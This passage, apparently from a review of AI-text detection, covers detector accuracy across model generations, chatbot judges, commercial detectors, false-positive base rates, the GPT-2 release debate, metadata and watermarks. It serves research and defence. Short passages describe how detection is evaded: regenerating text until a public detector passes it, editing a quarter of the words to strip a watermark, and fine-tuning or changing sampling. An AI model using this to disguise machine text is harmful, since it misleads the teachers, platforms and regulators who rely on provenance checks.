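| Probability threshold | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| ReMoDetect | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

ReMoDetect catches text from the model without preference training as well as it catches text from the others, and the older detectors catch it much more easily. Lee and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning already teaches a model what people prefer, because people chose the example answers. That is plausible, but it means the result can't show an effect of stronger preference training. Phi-3 and OLMo also differ in their pretraining data, which could explain the older detectors' results. The OLMo-3 test by Basani and Chen avoids that problem by starting every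 variant from the same base model. Its results suggest that text is easier to detect after preference training, but the difference is only a handful of texts.

### Size among post-trained models

Model size has little effect on detection in the Phi-3 columns. The largest model has almost four times as many parameters as the smallest, but ReMoDetect's AUC does not fall between them, and the two zero-shot methods lose 2 or 3 points. OpenAI's detector loses 6, but it was hardly better than guessing even on the smallest model.

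Anand and colleagues cover a wider range with six instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. Pangram flagged these shares of about 500 texts from each:

| Parameters | Texts flagged (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.5B | 99.2 |
| 1.5B | 99.0 |
| 3B | 97.4 |
| 7B | 98.6 |
| 14B | 98.8 |
| 32B | 98.2 |

The largest model has 64 times as many parameters as the smallest, but Pangram's detection rates for the two differ by one percentage point. Among the GPT-2 models, a much smaller increase in size clearly affected RoBERTa's matched error rate. However, detection rates this close to 100% could hide a real trend. If the small models' texts score far above Pangram's threshold and the large models' texts only just above it, Pangram will still flag nearly all of both.

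Results on the three Claude 3 models, whose sizes Anthropic has not published, hint at such a trend for some detectors. Lee and colleagues describe Haiku and Sonnet as smaller versions of Opus. Fast-DetectGPT's average AUC was 0.97 on Haiku and 0.93 on both Sonnet and Opus, while ReMoDetect's stayed between 0.98 and 0.99 on all three. The statistical signs Fast-DetectGPT relies on may fade as assistants improve while the signs of post-training remain, but three models are little evidence, and their post-training may have differed.

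Size could still matter by affecting how well a model can drop its usual style on request. In the experiment by Antoun and colleagues, LLaMA-2-70b-chat was the exception among the chat models. Detectors trained on its output got the highest scores overall but did slightly worse on other chat models. The researchers infer that the model followed the instruction to continue the web page particularly well, which made its text more like a base model's.

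## How detectors perform on current frontier models

Frontier developers rarely publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't test directly whether the size trend has continued. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* that the designs of major models are often secret too. Most recent studies instead compare successive generations or versions of models. A new version can differ from the last in its training data, design and post-training as well as its size, so if its text is harder to detect, size is only one possible reason.

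### Fifteen chatbots judging one another's text

A general-purpose chatbot can act as a detector when asked whether a person or a machine wrote a text. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as both generators and judges. Two of the models date from 2023 and early 2024, five from 2024 and 2025, and eight from 2026. The study reused 1,000 human texts from a public collection and the matching prompts that an earlier study had written for them. Each model produced 1,000 texts at temperature 1, most of them 150 to 300 words long. The judges had no examples to learn from.

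The table gives average error rates, in percent:

| Judges from | Missed texts by 2023–24 models | Missed texts by 2024–25 models | Missed texts by 2026 models | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 84.1 | 83.3 | 81.9 | 13.0 |
| 2024–25 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 48.1 | 36.5 |
| 2026 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 13.4 | 3.6 |

The oldest judges labeled almost all text human and were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The middle group caught more machine text but also wrongly flagged more than a third of the human writers. The newest judges made far fewer errors of both kinds.

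The miss rate depends much more on how new the judge is than on how new the generator is. Replacing the oldest judges with the newest lowers it by 68 to 77 percentage points, while replacing older generators with newer ones never raises it by more than 9. Still, the newest judges missed about twice as many texts by 2026 models as by earlier ones, which looks like the trend OpenAI saw in 2019.

That average hides a split among the eight newest judges. The accuracies below, in percent, are averages of each judge's results on the individual generators:

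| Judge | Seven older generators | Eight generators from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 99.1 | 97.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.5 | 79.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 86.7 | 83.2 |

The five best judges lose less than 2 points on the newest text, and GPT-5.5 loses almost nothing. Most of the extra misses come from the three weakest judges. Zellers and colleagues found something similar with Grover, where a large enough detector made up for a larger generator.

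Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge, with an average accuracy of 99.2%. Its worst result, 94.2%, was on its own text. Four judges did significantly better on their own output than on text by other models of the same generation, and three did significantly worse, so models had no general advantage in recognising their own writing.

Because the human texts were public, the newest judges may have been trained on some of them, which could have helped them avoid labeling human text as machine-written. But training on the human texts can't explain why they caught so much more machine text, since Yuan and colleagues generated that text for the study. The improvement is recent enough that older conclusions about chatbot judges no longer hold. In March 2026, *Detecting the Machine* still found that prompting a chatbot performed far worse than fine-tuning a classifier, but the strongest judge it tested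 was GPT-4o-mini.

### The judges of late 2026

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, tracked the same improvement across 72 models, using a sample of 860 documents that included human drafts a model had rewritten or polished. GPT-4o (2024) judged the authorship of the prose correctly 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 (2025) 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) 94%. Among the 61 models with a score on a general capabilities index, that score correlated with accuracy at 0.94.

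Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each detected 97% of the fully machine-written texts in a much larger collection of 36,427 documents. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works at Pangram, but the result does little to promote the company's specialised product, since a general chatbot matched it.

The judges could have seen many of the documents in training. On 200 stories written after the judges' training data ended, including some by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

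Desai and colleagues also asked the judges to name the company whose model wrote each text. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models, the latest from October 2026. Fable 5.2, which was given no list of candidates, named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. It named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by 2026 models. Each company seems to have a house style that carries over from one model to the next.

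This bears on whether the newest models write like people. The total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality: if A and B are two companies' text distributions and H is any distribution of human text, then

TV(A, B) ≤ TV(A, H) + TV(H, B)

Near-perfect sorting means TV(A, B) is close to 1 for each pair of companies, so A and B can't both be close to H. At least two of the three companies must have a distance from human text of roughly 0.5 or more, at least for texts of this kind. An ideal detector would be at least 75% accurate on text from either of those two companies. This bound is loose, but it doesn't depend on which human texts researchers choose for comparison.

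### Independent tests of commercial detectors

Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai sell trained detectors without fully disclosing how they work. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared the three with an open-source detector based on RoBERTa. According to Pangram, the study used 1,992 human texts from before 2020 and the same number of machine texts.

The commercial detectors did far better than the open-source ones. The Becker Friedman Institute's research brief *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) reports near-zero error rates for Pangram, while open-source detectors flagged up to 78% of human texts as AI-generated. Jabarian and Imas write that only Pangram kept its false positive rate below 0.5% without losing accuracy. All three commercial tools were less accurate on passages of under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the University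 of Chicago's business school.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the same three products on human passages by 99 writers and on AI text from short prompts. None missed more than 0.7% of the AI text, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, but Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. Anand and colleagues also found that Originality.ai caught more AI text than some rivals but flagged more human text. In their ranking of seven detectors, Pangram scored 0.982, GPTZero scored 0.909, and Originality.ai tied with one open-source method at 0.897.

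The generators in Jabarian and Imas's study are now old. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) ran a more recent test in *Synthetic Sources?*, before auditing the web pages that AI search engines cite. They gave GPTZero and Pangram 200 human texts and 200 texts by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both detectors classified all 400 correctly. With only 200 AI texts, the true miss rate could still be nearly 2%.

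Pangram labelled 72 of 105 articles from seven websites as AI-generated and GPTZero labelled 73, or about 69% each, and they disagreed about 19. Journalists had identified the sites as publishers of low-quality AI content. No one knows how many of the articles a model wrote. The sites may publish some human work, or people may have edited the machine text, so the remaining 31% are not necessarily misses. But the gap from the perfect score suggests that clean samples from a short prompt are easier to detect than the AI text people publish.

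A detector's false positive rate also depends on whether texts it labels "mixed" count as detections. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram when only a plain "AI" label counted as a detection. When mixed labels and low-confidence results also counted, GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold.

### False alarms on the open web

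Developers report false positive rates far too low to check with a test of a few hundred texts. Pangram reports 0.004% for its version 4, and GPTZero also reports a rate close to zero.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran a much larger independent check. They tested Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, when machine-written pages were so rare that almost any flag must be a mistake. It flagged two, a false positive rate of 0.01%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably below 0.04%, which is consistent with the company's claim.

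A smaller detector whose weights Pangram has published did much worse. It flagged 1,593 of the same pages, or 8%, although Visokay and colleagues had set its threshold to flag 1% of human text in standard test collections. Its false positive rate was 4.5% on pages entirely in English and 28.5% on bilingual pages. The mistakes clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. A threshold that works on essays and news articles may therefore fail badly on other material.

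### Other languages

Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on text in languages other than English, including Chinese, German, Russian and Italian. Pangram 4 caught 71% of the machine texts, Pangram's open model caught 36%, and Binoculars caught 15%. The generators dated from around 2023, so the test doesn't cover frontier models, but it does show that English results can't be assumed to hold for other languages, even with a good commercial detector and old generators.

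The studies of newer models provide little evidence about how detectors perform on non-English text. Desai and colleagues left non-English texts out of their count of false positives because they suspected that some were machine-translated. Nakajima and Mizuno used only English abstracts.

### What happens when a new model comes out

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) reports that when the model rewrote abstracts of scientific papers, the detector Pangram labelled only 34% of the results as AI-written or AI-assisted. Pangram had been nearly perfect on rewrites by older models. Its detection rate on GPT-5.4 rose substantially after an update in May.

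Pangram itself reported at the time that it caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text. Ren and colleagues, who received free use of the detector from the company, don't know why the results differ so much, but suggest that text length or their unusual prompt may be responsible. Both figures could be right for the texts each was measured on, in which case a single detection rate for a new model means little.

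Nakajima and Mizuno studied such failures systematically, using 23 models that OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each model extracted the key points of 4,000 human-written abstracts from before 2019, then wrote new abstracts from those points. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller version of RoBERTa on different combinations of these rewrites. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human-written abstracts.

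Detectors trained on a model's own output caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier models caught at least 85% of rewrites for 18 of the 20 models with a predecessor in the study. They did far worse on the other two, catching 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, the first open-weight model in Meta's Muse family.

A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's own rewrites caught 97.4% of them. Training on the wrong models therefore accounts for more than 93 points of the fall from nearly 100% to 3.8%, and less than 3 points remain when the detector has the right examples. The wrong training data also accounted for most of the fall with GPT-2, but a smaller share of it, 16.7 of 20 points. Raising the permitted false positive rate to 5% did not prevent the collapses, and neither did replacing RoBERTa with a simple detector based on word frequencies.

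### A change of style, not a ladder

With GPT-2, detectors trained on text from the largest model also worked on text from the smaller ones. If each new frontier model were simply better at imitating human writing, a detector trained on the latest one should also work on earlier ones.

A detector trained on a newer model does not always catch an older model's text. Detectors trained on the three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, and a detector trained on GPT-4 caught about as few of GPT-5.4's. Nakajima and Mizuno compared 104 pairs of models, each pair from the same company. In 47 pairs, the detector trained on the older model caught fewer than half of the newer model's rewrites. In 41, the detector trained on the newer model caught fewer than half of the older model's. Failures in both directions suggest that the models' style changed, more than that their writing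 steadily became more human.

Differences in vocabulary explain much of the pattern. The researchers measured the distance between two models' word frequencies on a scale from 0 (identical frequencies) to 1 (no words in common). Detectors transferred worse as this distance grew, with a rank correlation of −0.85. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer had moved furthest in vocabulary from their closest predecessors. Contemporary models from rival companies could be much closer in vocabulary, and a detector trained on GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3.

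Pangram's miss rate on the same rewrites also varied by model, from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, though version 3.3.2 flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts. The miss rate was not significantly related to a model's release date. It did vary by subject, from 27% in the social sciences to 45% in the health sciences.

These rates are probably worse than for text a model wrote from scratch, because every rewrite keeps the points of a human abstract. But rewriting may be closer to how scientists use chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, now seven years old, missed more than two-thirds of each model's rewrites.

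### How far updating helps

Collecting samples from each new model and retraining works, as the 97.4% on Muse-Glimmer shows, but it's harder to cover all the models at once. Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways of doing so:

| Method | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed (%) | Human abstracts wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 23 separate detectors, any of which can flag a text | 1.4 | 11.9 |
| One detector trained on a mixture of all 23 models | 33.8 | 0.8 |

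Each separate detector adds some false alarms. The single detector avoids this but misses a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though it was trained on examples of them. With stricter thresholds, the separate detectors together raised as many false alarms as the single one, but they missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Ren and colleagues propose adapting a detector to the texts people submit to it, without waiting for labelled samples. The program starts with texts known to be human-written and a batch of unlabelled ones. It then looks for a rule that classifies as many of the unlabelled texts as possible as machine-written while still classifying the known human texts as human. This can work because texts by the same model resemble one another, so a new model's output forms a recognisable group in the batch.

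The researchers tested the idea on single sentences from abstracts. A conventional detector trained on text from Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of the sentences by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Detectors that adapted to the test texts did nearly as well as, or better than, detectors trained on text from the model that wrote the sentences. But the method needs a reasonably large batch of texts, so it suits a journal or a website better than a teacher with one essay.

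Human writing also changes, and keeping up with it may be harder than keeping up with the models. Ren and colleagues trained a detector on human and machine versions of abstracts from 2010 and tested it on later years. It correctly recognised 86% of human sentences from 2010 but only 73% of those from 2020. One of their adaptive detectors stayed at about 90%. Anyone training a detector today faces the same drift, and text from after 2022 is hard to verify as human.

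### Models and texts without good tests

The newest generators have had little testing. *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of mathematical writing, tested detectors on 100 proofs and 100 prose passages from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. For each model, Pangram 4 labelled at most a quarter of the proofs and at most a quarter of the prose passages as AI or mixed. The researchers' own detectors, built for mathematical writing, also did clearly worse on these two models than on earlier ones. The samples are small and the subject is unusual, but the result suggests that near-perfect scores on essays and news may not carry over to everything a frontier model writes.

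No published test seems to have measured how often detectors catch text by Claude Fable 5.2, or by any OpenAI model newer than GPT-6.1 Sol. Desai and colleagues used Fable 5.2 only as a judge. They had Gemini 4 Argon write texts for the test of naming companies, but that test doesn't show how often a detector would mistake Argon's text for human writing.

Most tests also assume a single author, so they don't cover text that a person and a model write together. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) recorded 99 people as they wrote, with and without help from models such as GPT-5.2, and tracked where each word came from. The same text can count as human or machine depending on how much AI help the definition allows, and detectors often did well under one definition but not under others. Nearly all the figures in this section are for text that no one had tried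 to disguise, and deliberate evasion can lower detection rates considerably.

### OpenAI's forecast, seven years later

In 2019 OpenAI expected text to become steadily harder to classify as models grew. The strongest recent evidence for this is that the 2026 judges missed about 6% or 7% of text from older generators and 13% from the newest. But the best judges' miss rate hardly rose, and trained detectors' biggest failures come from sudden changes of style.

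Matched tests, the closest equivalent to OpenAI's own, support the forecast even less. Nakajima and Mizuno's median detection rate for rewrites was 99.9% at a false positive rate of 1%, or about 0.6% errors on an evenly split set. OpenAI's larger RoBERTa made 4% errors on nucleus samples from the 1.5B GPT-2. Scientific abstracts are a narrow genre, which makes the task easier, but these results don't suggest that detection is approaching its limit.

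Under the more pessimistic projection from the GPT-2 results, RoBERTa would do no better than chance on text from a model with 55 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion, but its text was the easiest of the 15 generators' for Yuan and colleagues' judges to detect.

All these generators are assistants, however, and OpenAI made its forecast from base models. The forecast could still be right for base models, whose text commercial detectors usually miss. Testing it would require a detector trained on samples from a frontier-sized base model, and the companies that own such models do not appear to have published such a test.

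## What the results imply for building and using detectors

Most of the large failures since 2019 came from training detectors on the wrong examples, which builders can often fix. Users face a different problem when machine text is rare, because even a detector with a low error rate can then be wrong about most of the texts it flags.

### What to put in the training set

A builder should start with output from the largest models available, because in OpenAI's tests detectors transferred much better from large GPT-2 models to small ones than the other way around. The training set should also include text from smaller models, since a detector usually makes the fewest errors on generators it has seen. For builders with little money, Pu and colleagues recommend replacing the very largest models with medium-sized ones. They lost little accuracy when they left out the largest version in each family.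 But even GPT-4's text cost them only about $450 for 5,000 short passages of each of three kinds of text.

Training data should also cover a variety of sampling settings. OpenAI's detectors trained only on top-k text failed on temperature-1 text from the same model, while mixing sampling methods and text lengths made detectors more reliable. The range of likely settings is narrower for chatbots. Yuan and colleagues looked up the defaults for their 15 models, and the most common were a temperature of 1 and a top-p at or close to 1. Prompts vary much more, so a training set for chatbot text should include rewrites, summaries and imitations of a given style as well as essays written from a one-line request.

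The human texts should also come from many sources, because Dubois and colleagues' detectors did much worse on human articles from an unfamiliar one.

When a new model comes out, a small test shows whether retraining is urgent. Detectors trained on text from a company's earlier models usually work on its next one, but Nakajima and Mizuno's failed badly on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, and fifty samples are enough to reveal a failure that large. The builder should then add the new model's output to the training data and keep the old data, because detectors trained on newer models often missed text from older ones. The builder should train a single detector on all the data, because Pu and colleagues found that voting among separate detectors worked poorly and averaging their weights worked even worse.

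### When the generator is not public

Someone who can't run a model may still find some of its output. Zellers and colleagues point out that when a platform blocks an account for spreading machine-written stories, those stories become training examples for a detector. In their tests, a few examples from the largest Grover were useful only alongside thousands from the next size down. Those two generators shared a design and training data, so a builder without access to a similar generator should expect less benefit from a few examples.

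The developer can make this much easier by publishing samples before the model. The dataset OpenAI released in May 2019 gave detector builders text from the 774M model three months before that model's public release, and from the 1.5B model six months before its release. A fixed collection of samples is also much less useful to a propagandist than the model, because it can't be used to generate stories on new subjects. OpenAI included samples from a version of GPT-2 it had fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, so that others could study how fine-tuning affects detection.

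However, the head start covers only the sampling methods in the collection. OpenAI's May samples did not include any text generated with nucleus sampling. A detector trained on the 1.5B model's temperature-1 text later scored 77% on its nucleus samples, and one trained on its top-k text scored 73%, compared with 96% for a detector trained on nucleus samples. Training on both temperature-1 and top-k text might have worked better, but OpenAI did not report results for that combination.

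Today anyone can buy text from a commercial chatbot on the day it is released and use it to train a detector, much as they would use a published collection. A detector trained without such text can be useless, as Pu and colleagues' detector was on GPT-4's news articles when its training data included nothing from GPT-3 or GPT-4. Detector builders still lack this access to models that companies keep internal and to the base models behind commercial chatbots.

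### The 2019 dispute over releasing generators

Zellers and colleagues argued that publishing strong generators helps defenders, since their best detector of Grover's articles was Grover itself. They wrote that there would be "little recourse" against attacks if developers kept such models private. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers gave two more reasons for publishing. He thought the generators of the time were too weak and too hard to control to do much damage. He also thought a serious propagandist would not need the published weights, since training the largest Grover had cost only about $35,000.

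Vanya Cohen, who had built a replica of GPT-2, also argued that by withholding the model, OpenAI slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

Solaiman and colleagues accepted that releasing a model helps defence, but replied that it also enables misuse and that the defences "are not impenetrable". An attacker can fine-tune a published model or change its sampling method, and either can defeat a detector that worked on the original.

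The two groups behaved more alike than their arguments suggest. The Grover team published its smaller models openly but gave the largest only to research teams that applied, more than 30 of them. Zellers called this vetting slow, and he disliked that his group had made up the rules on its own.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a detector needs the generator's weights or only its output. OpenAI's results suggest that output is enough, because RoBERTa detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 of the same size did, and RoBERTa can be trained to do this from samples alone. But OpenAI had far more samples than the Grover team, and starting from the generator's own weights may help most when samples are scarce. Researchers also need the weights to find out what an attacker could do by fine-tuning the model. For detecting text from an unmodified model, though, a large collection of samples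 seems to offer most of the benefit of the weights at much less risk.

Publishing a detector involves a similar trade-off. OpenAI acknowledged in November 2019 that its public detector would also help people evade detection. An attacker with a copy can generate many versions of a text and keep one that passes. If the detector catches each version independently with 95% probability, the attacker needs 20 attempts on average. At 99.9%, the average is 1,000, which still takes little computing for a short text.

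### How often a flag is right

A detector's accuracy does not tell a user how likely a flagged text is to be machine-made, because that also depends on how common machine text is. Let b be the share of all texts that are machine-made, t the share of machine texts the detector catches, and f its false positive rate. Then:

share of flagged texts that are machine-made = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

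Suppose 1 text in 100 is machine-made and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. Out of 10,000 texts, 100 are machine-made, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 human texts, or 495. Only 95 of the 590 flagged texts, or 16%, are machine-made.

The last three columns below give the percentage of flagged texts that are machine-made when machine text makes up 1%, 10% or 50% of the total.

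| Machine texts caught (%) | Human texts flagged (%) | 1% machine-made | 10% machine-made | 50% machine-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 16.1 | 67.9 | 95.0 |
| 99 | 1 | 50.0 | 91.7 | 99.0 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 91.0 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 99.0 | 99.9 | over 99.9 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 98.1 | 99.8 | over 99.9 |

These figures explain why OpenAI estimated in August 2019 that a deployed system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. When 1 text in 100 is machine-made, 91% of a detector's flags are correct at 99.9% accuracy, and 99% are correct at 99.99%. Even 99.9% accuracy is too low for some uses, because half of the flags are wrong when only 1 text in 1,000 is machine-made.

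The detector in the last row misses half of all machine text, but its flags are more reliable than those of the 99.9% detector when machine text is rare. For anyone who acts on individual flags, the false positive rate therefore matters much more than the share of machine text caught. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* suggests that even a 1% false positive rate is unlikely to be good enough for spam detection or education.

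Checking such a low rate takes a lot of human text. If a detector flags none of 300 human texts, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 1%. To show that the rate is probably below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 human texts with no false alarms. Pangram's two false alarms on about 20,000 old web pages come close to that standard for ordinary English pages, but they are weak evidence about poems, proofs or text in other languages.

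### OpenAI's withdrawn classifier

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI released a new public detector. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that on a difficult set of English texts, it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Those rates would give an accuracy of 58.5% on a set split evenly between AI and human text.

At those rates, if a chatbot wrote 10 of the 100 essays a teacher received, the classifier would flag two or three of the chatbot's essays and eight of the students' own. If a chatbot wrote only one of the 100, 97% of the flags would be false.

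A varied training set doesn't guarantee a usable detector. OpenAI had followed much of the advice above, training the classifier on text from many models, including other organisations' models, and pairing machine and human texts on the same topics. It still withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy. OpenAI had warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and could give wrong results with high confidence on text unlike its training data, and had told users not to base decisions mainly on the result. It had also noted that no detector can tell whether a person or a model wrote out the first 1,000 prime numbers, because the correct answer is always the same.

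### Pooling posts from many accounts

A detector that misses almost all generated text can still be useful to someone investigating a large group of accounts. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, one of OpenAI's partners, fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. They generated about 50 texts with each of the four models and tested Grover's public detector on them. The detector caught only a small percentage, far lower than for the original GPT-2, but it almost always classified human text correctly. In the report by Solaiman and colleagues, the Middlebury researchers argue that if such a detector flags even 1% or 2% of a network's posts, experts can reasonably suspect that someone is using a language model.

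Suppose a network has published 1,000 machine-written posts and the detector flags 1% of them, or about 10. If the detector wrongly flags 1 human post in 1,000, a network of human writers with as many posts would get one flag on average. The chance of it getting 10 or more would be less than one in a million. But if the false positive rate is 1%, the human network would also get about 10 flags, and the flags would not distinguish the two networks. The argument holds only if the false positive rate is well below the share of machine text caught. The Middlebury test was too small to show whether Grover's detector met that condition.

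The calculation also assumes that false alarms are independent. But Visokay and colleagues found that they can cluster on particular websites, so accounts that all repost from such a site could collect many false flags. An investigator can reduce this risk by running the same detector on human accounts that post similar material.

Pooling also requires knowing which accounts belong together, and the wording of their posts rarely settles that.

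### Metadata

Platforms usually link accounts through metadata, which is information about a text other than its words. Solaiman and colleagues give as examples how long someone took to write a text, how many accounts share an internet address, and who is connected to whom. Research on automated accounts has also used time zones, devices and patterns of deleting posts. Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter have described using such signals, which also work against spam written by people.

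None of this evidence depends on how closely a model imitates human writing. If 40 accounts at one address each publish a 500-word comment within the same minute, the pattern looks just as suspicious whether GPT-2 or a far better model wrote the comments. Metadata therefore becomes more valuable as text gets harder to classify. OpenAI expected more platforms, including educational ones, to track it.

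Metadata has its own weaknesses. An operator can spread accounts over many addresses and slow down their posting. Metadata is also usually evidence of automation or coordination, not authorship. A 2,000-word essay that appears in a student's document all at once may come from a chatbot, or the student may have written it in another program.

### Watermarks

A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's word choices that someone with a secret key can check. A program normally uses random numbers to pick each word from the model's probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a watermarking program instead computes those numbers from the key and the previous few words. In a simplified version, a model gives "cup" and "mug" equal probability, and the key determines which one is used. A human writer's choice will match the key half the time, while the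 model's always will. A human text has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the key on 20 such choices in a row. The choices still look random to anyone without the key, so the watermark could in principle identify text from a model that imitates human writing perfectly.

Watermarking works only where the model has more than one suitable next word. Short passages contain few such choices, and so do factual statements and computer code, where often only one continuation is correct. Editing also removes the pattern. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's watermark is detectable in about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, but in only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. A drop that steep is plausible if each choice depends on the words before it. If it depends on the previous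 four, a choice can be checked only when all five words are unchanged, and random changes to a quarter of the words would leave only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the choices checkable. The base-rate arithmetic applies here too. If 1 passage in 100 carries the watermark, a detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would be right about only 45% of the passages it flags.

A detected watermark doesn't prove authorship either. Anthropic notes that its mark shows only that Claude was probably involved, and a person's own writing carries the mark after Claude translates it. A missing watermark proves even less, because the text may come from another company's model. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can use sampling code without a watermark, so watermarking would not have worked for the published GPT-2.

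In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) still listed OpenAI's text watermark as unreleased research. The EU's AI Act changed this by requiring providers to mark generated text from August 2026. Three large developers now use text watermarks:

- Google watermarks most of its generated text with its own system, SynthID, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*.
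- Anthropic uses a version of the same method. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, though some older ones may not carry the mark reliably if a user changes the sampling settings.
- OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, and other developers who use its models can opt in, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*.

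Most people who might want to check a text still can't. Anthropic offers detection only to approved organisations such as regulators, news media, researchers and schools, and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes offering it to researchers first. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, who proposed this family of watermarks in 2022 and co-authored OpenAI's withdrawn classifier, was "disappointed" by the lack of effective tools for the public. But a public checker would have the same drawback as a public classifier, because people could keep editing a text until the checker no longer detected the watermark.
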